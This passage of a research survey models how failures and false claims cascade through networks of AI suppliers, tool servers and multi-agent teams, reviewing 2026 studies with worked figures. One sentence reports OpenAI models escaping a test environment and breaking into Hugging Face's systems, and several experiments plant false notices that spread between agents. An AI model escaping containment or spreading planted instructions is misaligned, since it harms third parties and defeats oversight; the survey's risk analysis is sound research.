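They also ban loops, so that a program can process every agent after its suppliers. Without the ban, their rule could have more than one solution. For example, two agents that read each other's work could each count as blocked because the other was, even if neither had failed, much as two banks with no cash that owe each other money can both pay nothing. A program could avoid this, even with loops, by starting from the agents that failed and following links outwards.

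To fit real loops into the graph, Narayanan and Nagaraj make a separate copy of each agent for every round, up to a fixed limit. A writer and a reviewer that exchange drafts five times become ten nodes. This works if the software actually stops after five rounds. If each round multiplied an error by 1.25, the copies would show it roughly tripling by the end of the fifth. But the graph leaves out any loop that nobody has declared. A graph without loops has a spectral radius of zero, so a linear model run on it will always show small disturbances dying out.

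## What do the maps drawn so far show, and what do they miss?

No public map shows which running agents depend on which models, tools and hosts. Researchers have instead mapped the parts that leave public traces, such as news of deals between companies, lists of tool servers, configuration files and the family trees of downloadable models. Nearly all of these maps show strong concentration, but some of that concentration comes from how the researchers collected their data.

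### Companies

Cen and colleagues drew the widest map. Their software started from 36 developers of large models and searched Google for news of deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and extracted who supplied, funded or worked with whom. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

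Each link stands for one type of tie between two organisations in one month, so a relationship that lasts many months is counted many times. Microsoft and OpenAI alone account for at least 134 links, because the documents record investment in 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39.

In a version of the map that counts each tie once, Google has the most links (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). The 15 best-connected companies differ much less in downstream reach than in links. They have between 206 and 1,345 links, but each can reach between 1,090 and 1,817 organisations within two steps. A score called SpringRank, which places suppliers above their customers even when a network has loops, puts the chip manufacturer TSMC at the top of the supply chain, although TSMC is not among the 15 companies with the most links.

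The top 10% of companies hold 80% of the links overall, about 85% for computing hardware and for models, and 71% for data. Cen and colleagues also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the shares and equals 1 if one company has everything. Its reciprocal is the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same value. For models this is about 28, although that part of the map includes 1,204 companies. But a search that starts from 36 model developers will find most of its links around those 36, however concentrated the industry is.

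They also conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their three measures support this, but the third, the reciprocal of the HHI, also rises, which points towards less concentration.

Cen and colleagues illustrate loops in the map but do not count them. For example, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42, G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The map records this last tie as supply from Microsoft to OpenAI, so all the arrows in this chain lead away from Microsoft. The loop appears only if OpenAI's payments have their own link, which a model of unpaid debts would need.

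The map also has no obvious barriers that would stop a cascade. A clustering algorithm found several clusters, but about 55% of the links run between them. In the ten-bank example, the split into two groups limited a large loss only because there were no debts between the groups.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 extracted relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status. This is good evidence that most links on the map exist, but it does not measure how many are missing. About 80% of the links rest on a single document.

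### Tool servers and the applications that use them

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote MCP servers in June 2025. The sample took 150 servers from the public directory of Smithery, a company that also hosts servers, and 29 from the official MCP registry. Only 76 accepted a connection, and 65 of those (86%) had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The HHI was 0.736, and American competition authorities consider a market above 0.25 highly concentrated.

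The sample exaggerates this figure. All 56 reachable servers from Smithery's directory are on Smithery's own domain, so the sample may count one company's choice of network 56 times. If all 56 are on Cloudflare, which the shared domain makes likely, only nine of the 20 servers from the official registry are on Cloudflare. The HHI for those 20 servers alone would be about 0.28, which is still high but based on a small sample.

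An address also shows only who receives the traffic first. Cloudflare often passes requests to a machine elsewhere, so two servers with Cloudflare addresses may run on different hosts, and a third with another address may share a host with one of them. Smithery's servers also all depend on a single login service. If it failed, agents could lose access to all 56 even if the servers and the network were working.

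In a much larger study, *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Servers published by established companies supply about 5% of the tools but receive 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about one in five, to download records.

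The same study points to a dependency that none of the maps records: many servers are built with the same AI coding tool. The share of new servers built with help from an AI coding tool rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and 69% of all AI-assisted servers involved Claude Code. If a coding tool tends to make a particular mistake, many unrelated servers could contain it.

Neither study shows which applications use which servers. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected these links from configuration files, in which developers list the servers an application may call. By June 2026 it had 78,302 candidate servers and 16,165 software projects that seemed to use MCP, but only 5,138 links between them. Even if each link led to a different server, 93% of the servers would have no recorded user.

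Much of this emptiness must come from the method. Tounoussi and colleagues looked for configuration files in twelve fixed places and could match only 65% of the entries they found to a known server. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications and found that 85% list their servers in a file. These files have no standard name, and the most common one, mcp.json, appears in only 31% of the applications that use files. Any search for fixed names will therefore miss many dependencies, including those of the 15% of applications that keep their lists only in a database.

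In percolation theory, a link missing from a map has the same effect as a link that has failed. Suppose a random graph averages four links per node. If a map records fewer than a quarter of them, it will show no giant component, and a cascade model run on the map will predict that nothing spreads far.

Majeed and colleagues also measured something close to a link's strength. In 63% of the applications, tool calls can run without a person's approval, and 20% have no list limiting which tools the model may use. A bad instruction or a false result can pass through such an application without anyone seeing it, although 91% of all the applications keep logs that could help afterwards.

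Maps of tools also go out of date quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 historical versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each, so a server may behave differently a few months after a researcher records it.

### Families of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. Developers made many of these by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower purpose. Laufer and colleagues traced 191,072 links from a parent model to a model fine-tuned from it.

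They also counted about 120 million pairs of siblings, which shows how large the hubs are. A parent with *n* children has *n(n − 1)/2* pairs of siblings, so one parent with 500 children contributes 124,750. The total means that the average fine-tuned model shares its parent with about 1,250 others. The links are as concentrated as if the fine-tuned models were divided equally among about 150 parents.

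The families are wide but mostly shallow. Only 40,922 chains run from a grandparent through a parent to a child, so a fine-tuned model has on average 0.21 fine-tuned children, a branching ratio well below 1. A flaw in a popular base model could reach over a thousand others in one step, but a flaw that first arises in one of its children would usually stop there. IBM's Granite 3.1 is typical. Only two of its 18 direct descendants had any of their own, although one of those two started a large branch.

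These counts leave out models that developers compressed or merged, and they depend on developers naming the parent model. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions of related models but not their mistakes, so their work does not show how often a flaw survives fine-tuning. Proprietary models such as Claude are not on the site for others to adapt, and no figure shows how many agents run on each model.

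### How the figures compare with the models' assumptions

The organisational map is far more unequal than most theoretical networks. The top 10% of nodes hold about 20% of the link ends in a random graph with four links per node, about 32% in a large network grown by preferential attachment, and about 46% in a scale-free network with *γ* = 2.5. A power-law network would need a *γ* of about 2.1 to reach the 80% that Cen and colleagues found.

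This overstates the difference, because the figure counts each month's reports separately and the press writes about famous companies every month. Nobody tested whether the network follows a power law, so we can't conclude that it does. But a random graph without hubs is clearly a poor model of this industry.

Calculations in which hubs fail first are a better guide to AI services than the percolation result that networks with hubs withstand random failures. That result assumes that most failures hit small nodes, but the 51 high-disruption days that Downdetector recorded in one quarter came from four major AI apps, which are among the largest hubs.

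In Gai and Kapadia's random network, a bank that many others depend on is as likely as any other to be vulnerable, which allows long cascades. In the maps of tools, a server usually has many users and few suppliers, while an application has several suppliers and often no dependents, so a failure passes from the server to the application and stops.

Taken at face value, the maps suggest that common shocks are a greater danger than long cascades. However, they leave out the links between agents, which are the ones that could make cascades long.

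### Outages as natural experiments

When a provider fails suddenly, the services that stop must have depended on it, directly or indirectly. This can reveal links that no company has published.

Neither kind of map would have predicted that the Exchange Online outage of November 2026 would cut Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT off from users' mail. The organisational map shows 1,737 organisations within two steps of Microsoft, but not which of them use its mail service. Stein's download figures leave out the ready-made connectors that chatbot companies offer, which were the ones the outage cut off. The outage showed that three competing companies' products shared a dependency unrelated to their models.

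Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 is the closest real test of Sohail's finding. An oversized configuration file crashed software across its network, and for several hours many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although the fault was in neither company's models. Repeating Sohail's connection test during those hours would have shown how many tool servers went down together and which had another route.

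A service that keeps running during an outage is harder to interpret, because it may not depend on the failed provider, it may have a good fallback, or nobody may have needed the provider at the time. Overlapping failures can also hide whether a service has a fallback. When Claude and Grok failed together on 3 September 2026, Cursor's trouble showed that it uses both but not whether either could have replaced the other.

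### What public data cannot show

Many dependencies are documented only in private contracts, and Cen and colleagues used no confidential documents or paid databases. They also searched only in English and only from San Francisco. The gaps are probably largest for companies outside the United States and for small suppliers that get little public coverage.

Intermediaries hide other links. According to one entry on the organisational map, the Chinese company ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business, so an arrow from OpenAI to ByteDance would leave out Microsoft, whose outage could cut the connection. Gateways make links harder to map, because the model that answers can change from one request to the next. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) sorts 2,297 projects into clients, servers and gateways. This is a useful start, but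 Majeed and colleagues found errors in it. For example, a Google tool is listed as both a client and a server although it only calls servers, which adds a link in the wrong direction.

Even a company that depends on a model may not know which model or version it is using. Shelby points out that AI often comes inside a purchased product and isn't listed in the buyer's records, and that a provider can change the version behind an interface without notice.

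A model of load shifting needs call volumes, which are mostly unknown. Stein treats downloads as a sign of interest rather than use, because one download may lead to a million calls or none, and a remote server needs no download at all. Sohail counts a server that nobody uses the same as one that thousands of agents call every minute.

None of these maps links one running agent to another, so they cannot show how a false claim might spread between agents. Maps drawn in advance can also miss the paths that failures take. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The organisational map now records this as an incident, but nobody would have inferred from supplier relationships that a test at OpenAI could compromise Hugging Face.

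### Filling the gaps from totals

Bank supervisors have long faced a similar problem. They often know how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from all other banks together, but not who lent to whom. The usual solution is maximum entropy, which spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow. If bank *i* has lent *aᵢ* in total, bank *j* has borrowed *bⱼ*, and all interbank loans add up to *T*, the estimated loan from *i* to *j* is

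*xᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ / T*

Supervisors then adjust the figures so that no bank lends to itself. The method adds no information beyond the totals, but it shows nearly every bank lending to every other, which real banks don't do.

Suppose that 11 banks each have equity of 4 and have lent 20 to other banks, and that lenders recover nothing from a failed borrower. Maximum entropy spreads each bank's lending evenly, as ten loans of 2. If one bank fails, the others lose 2 each and survive. Now suppose the banks actually form a ring, and each has lent 10 to each of the two banks before it. The totals are the same, but the first failure costs two lenders 10 each, so they fail too, and the cascade continues until all 11 banks have failed.

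The error can also go the other way. In the earlier example of ten banks, a loss of 15 caused five failures when the debts stayed inside two groups, but it would have caused ten if the debts had been spread evenly.

Paolo Emilio Mistrulli of the Bank of Italy tested this in 2011 with records of the actual loans between Italian banks. Maximum entropy tended to underestimate contagion, but could overestimate it depending on the pattern of loans, the banks' capital and how much lenders recovered. In 2015, Kartik Anand, Ben Craig and Goetz von Peter proposed the opposite method, which fits the totals with as few links as possible. In their stress tests it overestimated contagion while maximum entropy underestimated it, so running both gives a range. The true figure may still fall outside that range, since the example of ten banks shows that spreading loans evenly does not always give the lower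 estimate.

The same approach could work for AI if providers disclosed how many calls they handle and companies disclosed how many they make. Suppose three model providers handle 60%, 30% and 10% of the calls from 100 companies of equal size. Maximum entropy assigns every company the same 60/30/10 split, so an outage at the largest provider costs each company 60% of its calls. If each company actually uses a single provider, the same outage stops 60 companies and leaves 40 unaffected. The estimate overstates the damage if companies cannot operate on 40% of their calls, since it predicts that all 100 stop, and understates it if they can, since it predicts that none do.

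Totals also don't show whether a company needs both of its providers or keeps the second as a fallback, or whether the two share a host. Finding this out means asking the companies. EU financial firms already have to keep an inventory of their technology suppliers under DORA, so supervisors there could start with finance.

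## What do cascade models predict when applied to AI agents?

A supervisor with a complete inventory of suppliers would still need a cascade model to work out how far a failure would spread. The model needs figures for how often failures happen and how easily they spread. Several papers from 2026 apply such models to fleets of agents that share a foundation model, small teams of agents that read one another's work, and banks that buy AI services from the same vendors.

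### A loss that a larger fleet does not dilute

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, ask whether a firm can reduce its risk by spreading work over more agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. In their model, agent *k* loses

*Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ*

Here *J* is a shock that all agents share because they run on the same model. It equals *M* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. The agent's exposure to the shock is *aₖ*, which averages 1 across the fleet. The last term, *ξₖ*, is the agent's own loss, which is independent of the other agents' losses and averages *μ*.

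They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Let *w* be the share of cases that count as the worst. If *p* is no larger than *w*, the expected shortfall per agent in a growing fleet approaches

*Mp/w + μ*

The agents' own losses average out to *μ*, but the shared shock does not average out.

Suppose the shock has size 1 and a 1% chance of happening, and agents have no losses of their own. The average loss per agent is 0.01, while the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.20, however large the fleet. If every agent instead has its own independent 1% chance of losing 1, the average loss is the same but the tail shrinks:

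| Agents | Worst 5% of cases, independent losses | Worst 5% of cases, shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem assumes the shared shock without showing that one exists or how likely it is. Nagaraj and Lee simulate fleets of up to 2,048 agents, which checks the formula's algebra but not its assumptions.

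They advise limiting dependence on any single foundation model, but a supervisor using only their measure, the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases, could miss the benefit. Suppose half the fleet moves to a second model with its own independent 1% shock. Half the agents then fail about 2% of the time, instead of all of them failing 1% of the time. All these failures still fall within the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall stays at 0.20. It starts to fall only with a sixth model. Over the worst 1% of cases, the expected shortfall falls from 1.00 with one model to 0.51 with two and 0.22 with five.

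Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring cannot lower the corresponding floor for irreversible harm, because they assume that monitoring acts only after the harmful action. They would count a check that holds a payment until somebody approves it as prevention, so their conclusion does not apply to such checks.

### Cutting a fleet into blocks

Their second theorem applies the independent-cascade model to contagion on a random graph of agents, so the branching ratio is again *cq*, the average number of links times the chance that a compromise crosses each one. As before, ten links per agent and *q* = 0.2 give a ratio of 2, and a large outbreak reaches a share *S* = 80% of agents.

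By the same theorem, dividing the fleet into *m* isolated blocks of equal size caps an outbreak from a single starting point at *S/m*, which is 20% of the fleet with four blocks. The proof assumes that agents inside a block have as many links as before the split. But in a random graph, about three-quarters of an agent's links lead to the other three blocks. Cutting them leaves 2.5 links per agent and a branching ratio of 0.5, so no large outbreak can happen.

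| *cq* before the cut | Cap from the theorem, four blocks | Largest outbreak if nobody replaces the cut links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | none |
| 5 | 25% | 9% |
| 8 | 25% | 20% |

*S/m* is therefore an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. It is accurate if operators replace each lost link with one inside the block. They might well do this, since an agent that loses the one checking its work needs a replacement.

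The cap also fails if an outbreak starts in several blocks at once. Nagaraj and Lee concede this for attackers, who could still reach 80% of the fleet by compromising an agent in every block, but they treat accidents as starting at a single point. Yet a faulty update to a shared model, the event in their first theorem, could cause errors in every block on the same day. If the blocks have kept their density, an update that starts several errors in each will probably affect about 80% of the fleet again. If nobody replaced the cut links, each error reaches only two agents on average, including the one where it started, so ten errors per block would affect about 80 agents even in a fleet of a million. This protection comes from having fewer links, which also reduces cooperation between agents.

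The theorem also assumes that agents do not react to one another, which Nagaraj and Lee relax later in the paper.

### Errors in teams of five

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a cascade model to real language-model agents. Let *sᵢ(t)* be the probability that agent *i* holds an error in round *t*. Then

*sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]*

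where the product covers the agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. An agent that holds the error drops it with probability *δ* each round. An agent without it can pick it up from any of its sources, each of which succeeds with probability *β*. Unlike in the independent-cascade model, sources try again every round.

While few agents hold the error, the product term is close to a simple sum, and the model becomes linear. The error then grows if

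*β × spectral radius > δ*

To estimate *β* and *δ*, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and let them exchange messages for five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout. An agent counted as affected once its output contained the exact codeword. The spectral radii below follow from the layouts they describe:

| Layout | *β* | *δ* | Spectral radius | Agents affected at the end |
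|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (hub linked both ways to four workers) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some random links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | between 0 and 1.7 | 82% |

The result for the chain contradicts the criterion. No agent in the chain reads anything from further down, so the chain has no loops and its spectral radius is zero. The criterion predicts that the codeword would fade, but it reached 92% of the agents.

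The criterion tests whether an error can keep growing indefinitely, and a team of five is too small for that to matter. If each agent had one attempt to pass the codeword on and succeeded 96% of the time, the codeword would reach an average of 92% of a five-agent chain. In an endless chain, the same error would reach 25 agents on average and then stop. An operator who relied on the criterion would approve every workflow without loops, including ones in which nearly every error reaches the final output.

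For layouts with loops, the criterion has the opposite fault, because the fitted values of *δ* are so close to zero that almost any positive *β* passes the test. The design of the experiment probably explains these low values. An agent has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, as it might a false claim. Once a codeword had reached all five agents, Xie and colleagues also counted all of them as affected for the remaining rounds, so they could not have recorded an agent dropping it after that.

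The fitted curves are typically within three to seven percentage points of the observed ones. This is limited evidence for the model, because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four observations. The fit also gives all five agents the same starting probability, the average coverage after the first round. In the chain, the first agent reads no other agent, so its probability can only fall in the model. But the codeword must have started with that agent in most runs for coverage to reach 92%.

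*β* ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts, though it should vary little if it measured how susceptible an agent is. One possible reason is that a message has less influence when an agent reads four at once, which would fit a threshold model better than one in which each source has an independent chance of influencing the agent. Whatever the reason, an operator cannot measure *β* in a chain and use it to predict what a more connected team will do.

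Xie and colleagues also planted a more realistic error, an outdated notice about a data source, in teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. The error eventually affected every agent in five of the frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, even when a team included a reviewer. The notice was in the first agent's own instructions, which agents normally trust more than messages from other agents.

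In star-shaped teams, an error that began with the manager infected 100% of the team in both frameworks tested, while an error that began with a worker infected 16% in one and 10% in the other. The spectral radius is the same wherever the error starts, so the criterion cannot distinguish these cases. With the star's fitted *β* of 0.67, the equation predicts that a worker's error would reach the manager within a round or two and then spread to everyone else. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

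### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors do not always spread like codewords. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything written so far, then wrote its own version. A scoring program split each answer into claims, compared them with a list of verified facts, and combined the result with a language model's judgement to give a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst.

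In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next and found that 55% were corrected or weakened, only 7% got worse, and 15% were deleted or wrongly "corrected". These deletions and wrong corrections help explain why factual accuracy, a separate measure, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

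The improvement may have little to do with agents correcting one another. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the first position's average to six decimal places, and Llama 3's is identical to the third's, so the models evidently always wrote in the same order. Llama 3 might have scored 0.27 without reading anyone else's answer, so these runs cannot separate the effect of the chain from the difference between models. The scoring may matter too. Part of the score treats a claim as entirely unsupported if no fact on the list resembles it, so an agent can score higher by leaving out true but unusual claims.

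The two experiments still differ in whether agents can check the claim, which probably matters. An agent can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it cannot check a codeword or a notice about a company's database. A cascade model that uses one value of *δ* for all errors would therefore be wrong for most of them. Errors about a firm's own affairs, which agents did not learn about in training, seem likely to spread furthest.

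Jamshidi and colleagues don't settle whether such errors would die out if each answer had several readers, because they report corrected and weakened claims as a single total. If all the claims in that total were corrected, only the claims that stayed as bad or got worse, about 30% at each handover, would survive. Three readers per answer would then give a branching ratio of 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. If the claims in that total were all merely weakened, about 85% would survive and the ratio would be 2.5.

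### From an AI vendor to a banking crisis

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, connects AI suppliers to the models of bank default. The network has four layers: 60 AI vendors, 220 banks, 1,400 loans between banks, and the banks' customers. A simulated compromise passes through them as follows:

1. Each day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of compromising any other vendor that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering.
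2. Banks that use a compromised vendor may become impaired, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance rises with how much they use the vendor and how much they depend on AI in general.
3. Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4, the banks exposed to it lose 55% of that exposure multiplied by the impairment.
4. A bank defaults when these losses exceed 94% of its capital, and then passes on the full 55%.

The average results depend strongly on which vendor fails first:

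| First vendor compromised | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Defaults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical tier | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle tier | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Least critical tier | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated banks have about $48 trillion in assets combined, so the largest of these losses is a little over 3% of the total. Compromising two of the top vendors together impairs 187 banks and nearly doubles the loss.

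Leytes generated all the vendors, banks and links from probability distributions, and warns that no figure is a forecast for a real institution. The paper's main conclusion, that concentration among vendors causes the largest losses, follows partly from the simulation's setup, in which a few vendors serve most of the banks.

Two of the model's rules are more doubtful than its data. One is the third step, in which lenders lose money because a borrower's AI services malfunction, but a bank with faulty fraud screening can usually still repay its loans. Every default in the basic model depends on this rule, because no bank loses money on its outside assets.

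The first rule is also implausible, as Leytes partly acknowledges, because it lets vendors infect each other just for sharing a customer. Real attacks move through shared code and login systems. Most vendors share at least one bank, so under this rule each has about 41 others to infect. Leytes calculates that one compromised vendor would infect 22.8 others, but this counts some of them more than once. Correcting for that gives about 16, still far above 1.

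With these numbers, it should hardly matter which vendor fails first. Even a minor vendor that serves only one typical bank shares that bank with about ten other vendors, and would usually infect three or four of them before recovering. One of those would probably have many customers, so most vendors would soon be compromised. The reported average of six for the least critical tier is hard to reconcile with the stated rules, unless the simulation has a limit that the rules omit.

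The relative results may be more useful. Halving vendors' recovery speed raised the average loss by 45%. Increasing the density of loans between banks by 50% raised the loss in severe cases by 31%, which agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that dense links make large shocks worse.

### The missing numbers

None of these papers estimates how often a shared model fails in a way that harms many agents at once. Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem. In their formula, the part of the loss floor that comes from the shared shock is proportional to *p*, so a yearly chance of 1% makes that part ten times as large as a chance of 0.1% does. Telling these two rates apart from experience would take a very long time, because the probability of ten years without such a shock is 90% at the first rate and 99% at the second. Providers' incident records could help with outages,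 which are common, but there is no comparable record of false output.

The number of links between agents is just as uncertain, since no public map records them. Xie and colleagues' fitted values give a probability between 0.37 and 0.92 that a codeword crosses a link. If every agent's output had two readers, the branching ratio would be between 0.7 and 1.8, so the same fleet could be safe or at risk of a large cascade depending on which layout the probability came from. The Leytes model also requires estimates of how often a compromise passes between vendors and how much money a bank loses when its AI services fail.

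The easiest of these to measure is probably how readily agents accept what they read. A researcher can show an agent the same claim from one source, then from two or three, and count how often it agrees.

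## Do measured responses of AI agents predict how cascades spread among them?

Four studies have measured how readily AI agents go along with others, but only one compares a predicted cascade on a network with a cascade among live agents. Each study estimates a response function, the probability that an agent adopts a claim or action given how many of its neighbours have. Researchers can rarely measure this directly in people, who remember earlier trials when a situation is repeated. A language model that keeps no memory between prompts can face the same situation many times without earlier trials affecting its answers.

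### From one agent's answers to a cascade

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each prompt cast the model as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated that *m* of the *k* peers it followed supported the post. The model had to answer yes or no to sharing it. The share of yes answers in 200 queries for each combination of *m* and *k* gave the response function *f(m, k)*. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post.

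In the cascade itself, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. An agent that ends up with *m* sharing contacts has therefore had *m* chances to share, and the probability that it has done so is

*F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]*

Suppose an agent shares with probability 20% when one contact has shared and, if it did not share then, with probability 50% when a second has. The probability that it has shared after both is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If *f* were the same for every *m*, this would be the independent-cascade model. If *f* jumped from 0 to 1 at some value of *m*, it would be a threshold model. Measuring *f* replaces the assumptions that earlier models made about its shape.

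*F* can replace the threshold distribution in Gleeson and Cahalane's equation for cascades with a seed of a given size. Solving the equation gives the final size of the cascade on any network whose degrees the measurement covers, without querying the model again.

### A threshold that depends on the number of contacts

Mistral 7B followed neither of the usual threshold rules. Across the four posts, these were the points at which sharing became more likely than not:

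| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, to have shared a post before they shared it too. Under Watts's rule, the fraction would be the same in every row, and under Centola and Macy's, the number would be. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time, whatever the post, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time.

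Baumann and Starnini describe mixed evidence on whether people's responses depend on how many contacts they have. Among Skype users, the share of contacts who must adopt a feature or service before a user does seems not to depend on how many contacts the user has. Highly connected Twitter users, however, are less likely to share any given message, because they have more messages to attend to.

The post mattered most for agents with few contacts, as these figures show:

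| Post | Shares if 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares if 1 of 3 has | Seed that tips the random graph (average degree 5) | Seed that tips the scale-free network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a right to own guns | 100% | 82% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| For limiting migration | 41% | 20% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| For defunding the police | 69% | 23% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| For stopping migration | 4% | 2% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

One extra contact who has not shared a post can make an agent much less likely to share it. The branching ratio that Baumann and Starnini report for the gun post implies that the probability of sharing drops from 82% when one of three contacts has shared it to under 20% when one of four has. This may also help explain why, in the codeword experiment of Xie and colleagues, a message had much less effect when each agent read four others than when it read one.

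How agents respond to a single contact is not enough to predict which posts spread most easily. Agents were more likely to share the police post than the post for limiting migration when one of their two or three contacts had shared it, yet the police post needed a larger seed on both networks. An operator who measured only the response to one contact would have ranked these two posts in the wrong order.

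### How good the predictions were

To test the predictions, Baumann and Starnini put a live copy of the model at every node of networks with 1,000 agents. They used random graphs with average degrees of 2 and 5 and a scale-free network with an average degree of about 6, and ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and seed size. The cascade sizes and the seed sizes at which cascades tipped were both close to the predictions.

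The gun post on the sparse random graph was a hard test of the theory. Its branching ratio there is 0.79, so a cascade from a vanishingly small seed should die out. But the theory predicts that seeding about 1.6% of agents at random is enough for the post to reach roughly 73% of all agents, which is most of those the network connects at all. The live agents also produced a large cascade.

This success is partly a result of the experiment's design, and Baumann and Starnini say they expected it. Every live agent received the same prompt used in the measurement, with no memory and no information beyond the post, *m* and *k*. Replacing each agent's decision with a random draw at the measured probability should therefore not change the results if those probabilities are accurate. The comparison does confirm that the equation works on networks of this size, but it provides little evidence about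 agents that have more information.

Even here, the police post and, to a lesser extent, the post for limiting migration spread slightly earlier among live agents than the measured responses predicted. The 200 answers per case may have been too few, because near a tipping point a small error in the measured response has a large effect on the size of the cascade.

### What happens when the measurement leaves something out

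Simpler measurements predicted cascades badly. Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all the degrees in a network, so that it depended only on the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared the post. With this averaging, the predicted cascade size on the scale-free network was off by 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. These errors are averages over seed sizes from 0.5% to 30%.

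The average failed because it gave every degree equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that degree. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the scale-free network but received 94% of the weight. The averaged response therefore resembled that of a hub, which acts after only a small fraction of its contacts have. For the post about limiting migration, the averaged agent became more likely than not to share once 20% of its contacts had, while agents with three to five contacts, who make up most of the network, needed 37% to 46%. As a result, the averaged response predicted a large cascade from a seed of 1% or less, while the real tipping points were between 4% and 13%.

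This was the crudest possible average. Giving more weight to common degrees, or to the degrees that cascades reach most often, greatly reduced the error on the scale-free network, to between 4 and 15 points. But these weighted averages did worse than the crude one in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

Averaging can also underestimate a cascade, as it did by up to about 50 points for the gun post on the sparse random graph. The cascade there spreads through agents with few contacts, which share this post readily. Baumann and Starnini also showed that no correction based on the network alone would work, because the error differed by a factor of about two between posts whose responses depended equally strongly on an agent's number of contacts.

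Many earlier experiments put all the agents in one large group where everyone sees everyone. Baumann and Starnini imitated this by giving every agent the response they had measured at 155 contacts. Every network tipped from the smallest seed when they applied this response to the share of contacts, but hardly anything spread beyond the seed when they applied it to the number of contacts. The same data gave opposite forecasts, and either could be right only by chance.

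### Beliefs that outlast the pressure

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how peers affect whether two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B, accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. They calculated the probability of acceptance from the model's scores for the words for "adopt" and "decline", rather than by counting answers. The probability rose in an S-shaped curve as more of an agent's ten peers accepted the claim. Mistral became more likely than not to accept a forecast of 22°C once about two peers had, a forecast of 35°C once five had, and a forecast of 45°C once all ten had.

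Complex contagion would produce an S-shaped curve, but the prompt may be responsible for this one. It described the model as a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, unless the claim is clearly false. This is a threshold rule in words. When Banerjee and Moghaddas changed the description, a "hardened" character never accepted any claim and a "credulous" one accepted even implausible claims after a single peer had. The source mattered too. For a plausible claim, three experts had the same effect on Qwen as more than nine peers with a reputation for spreading rumours.

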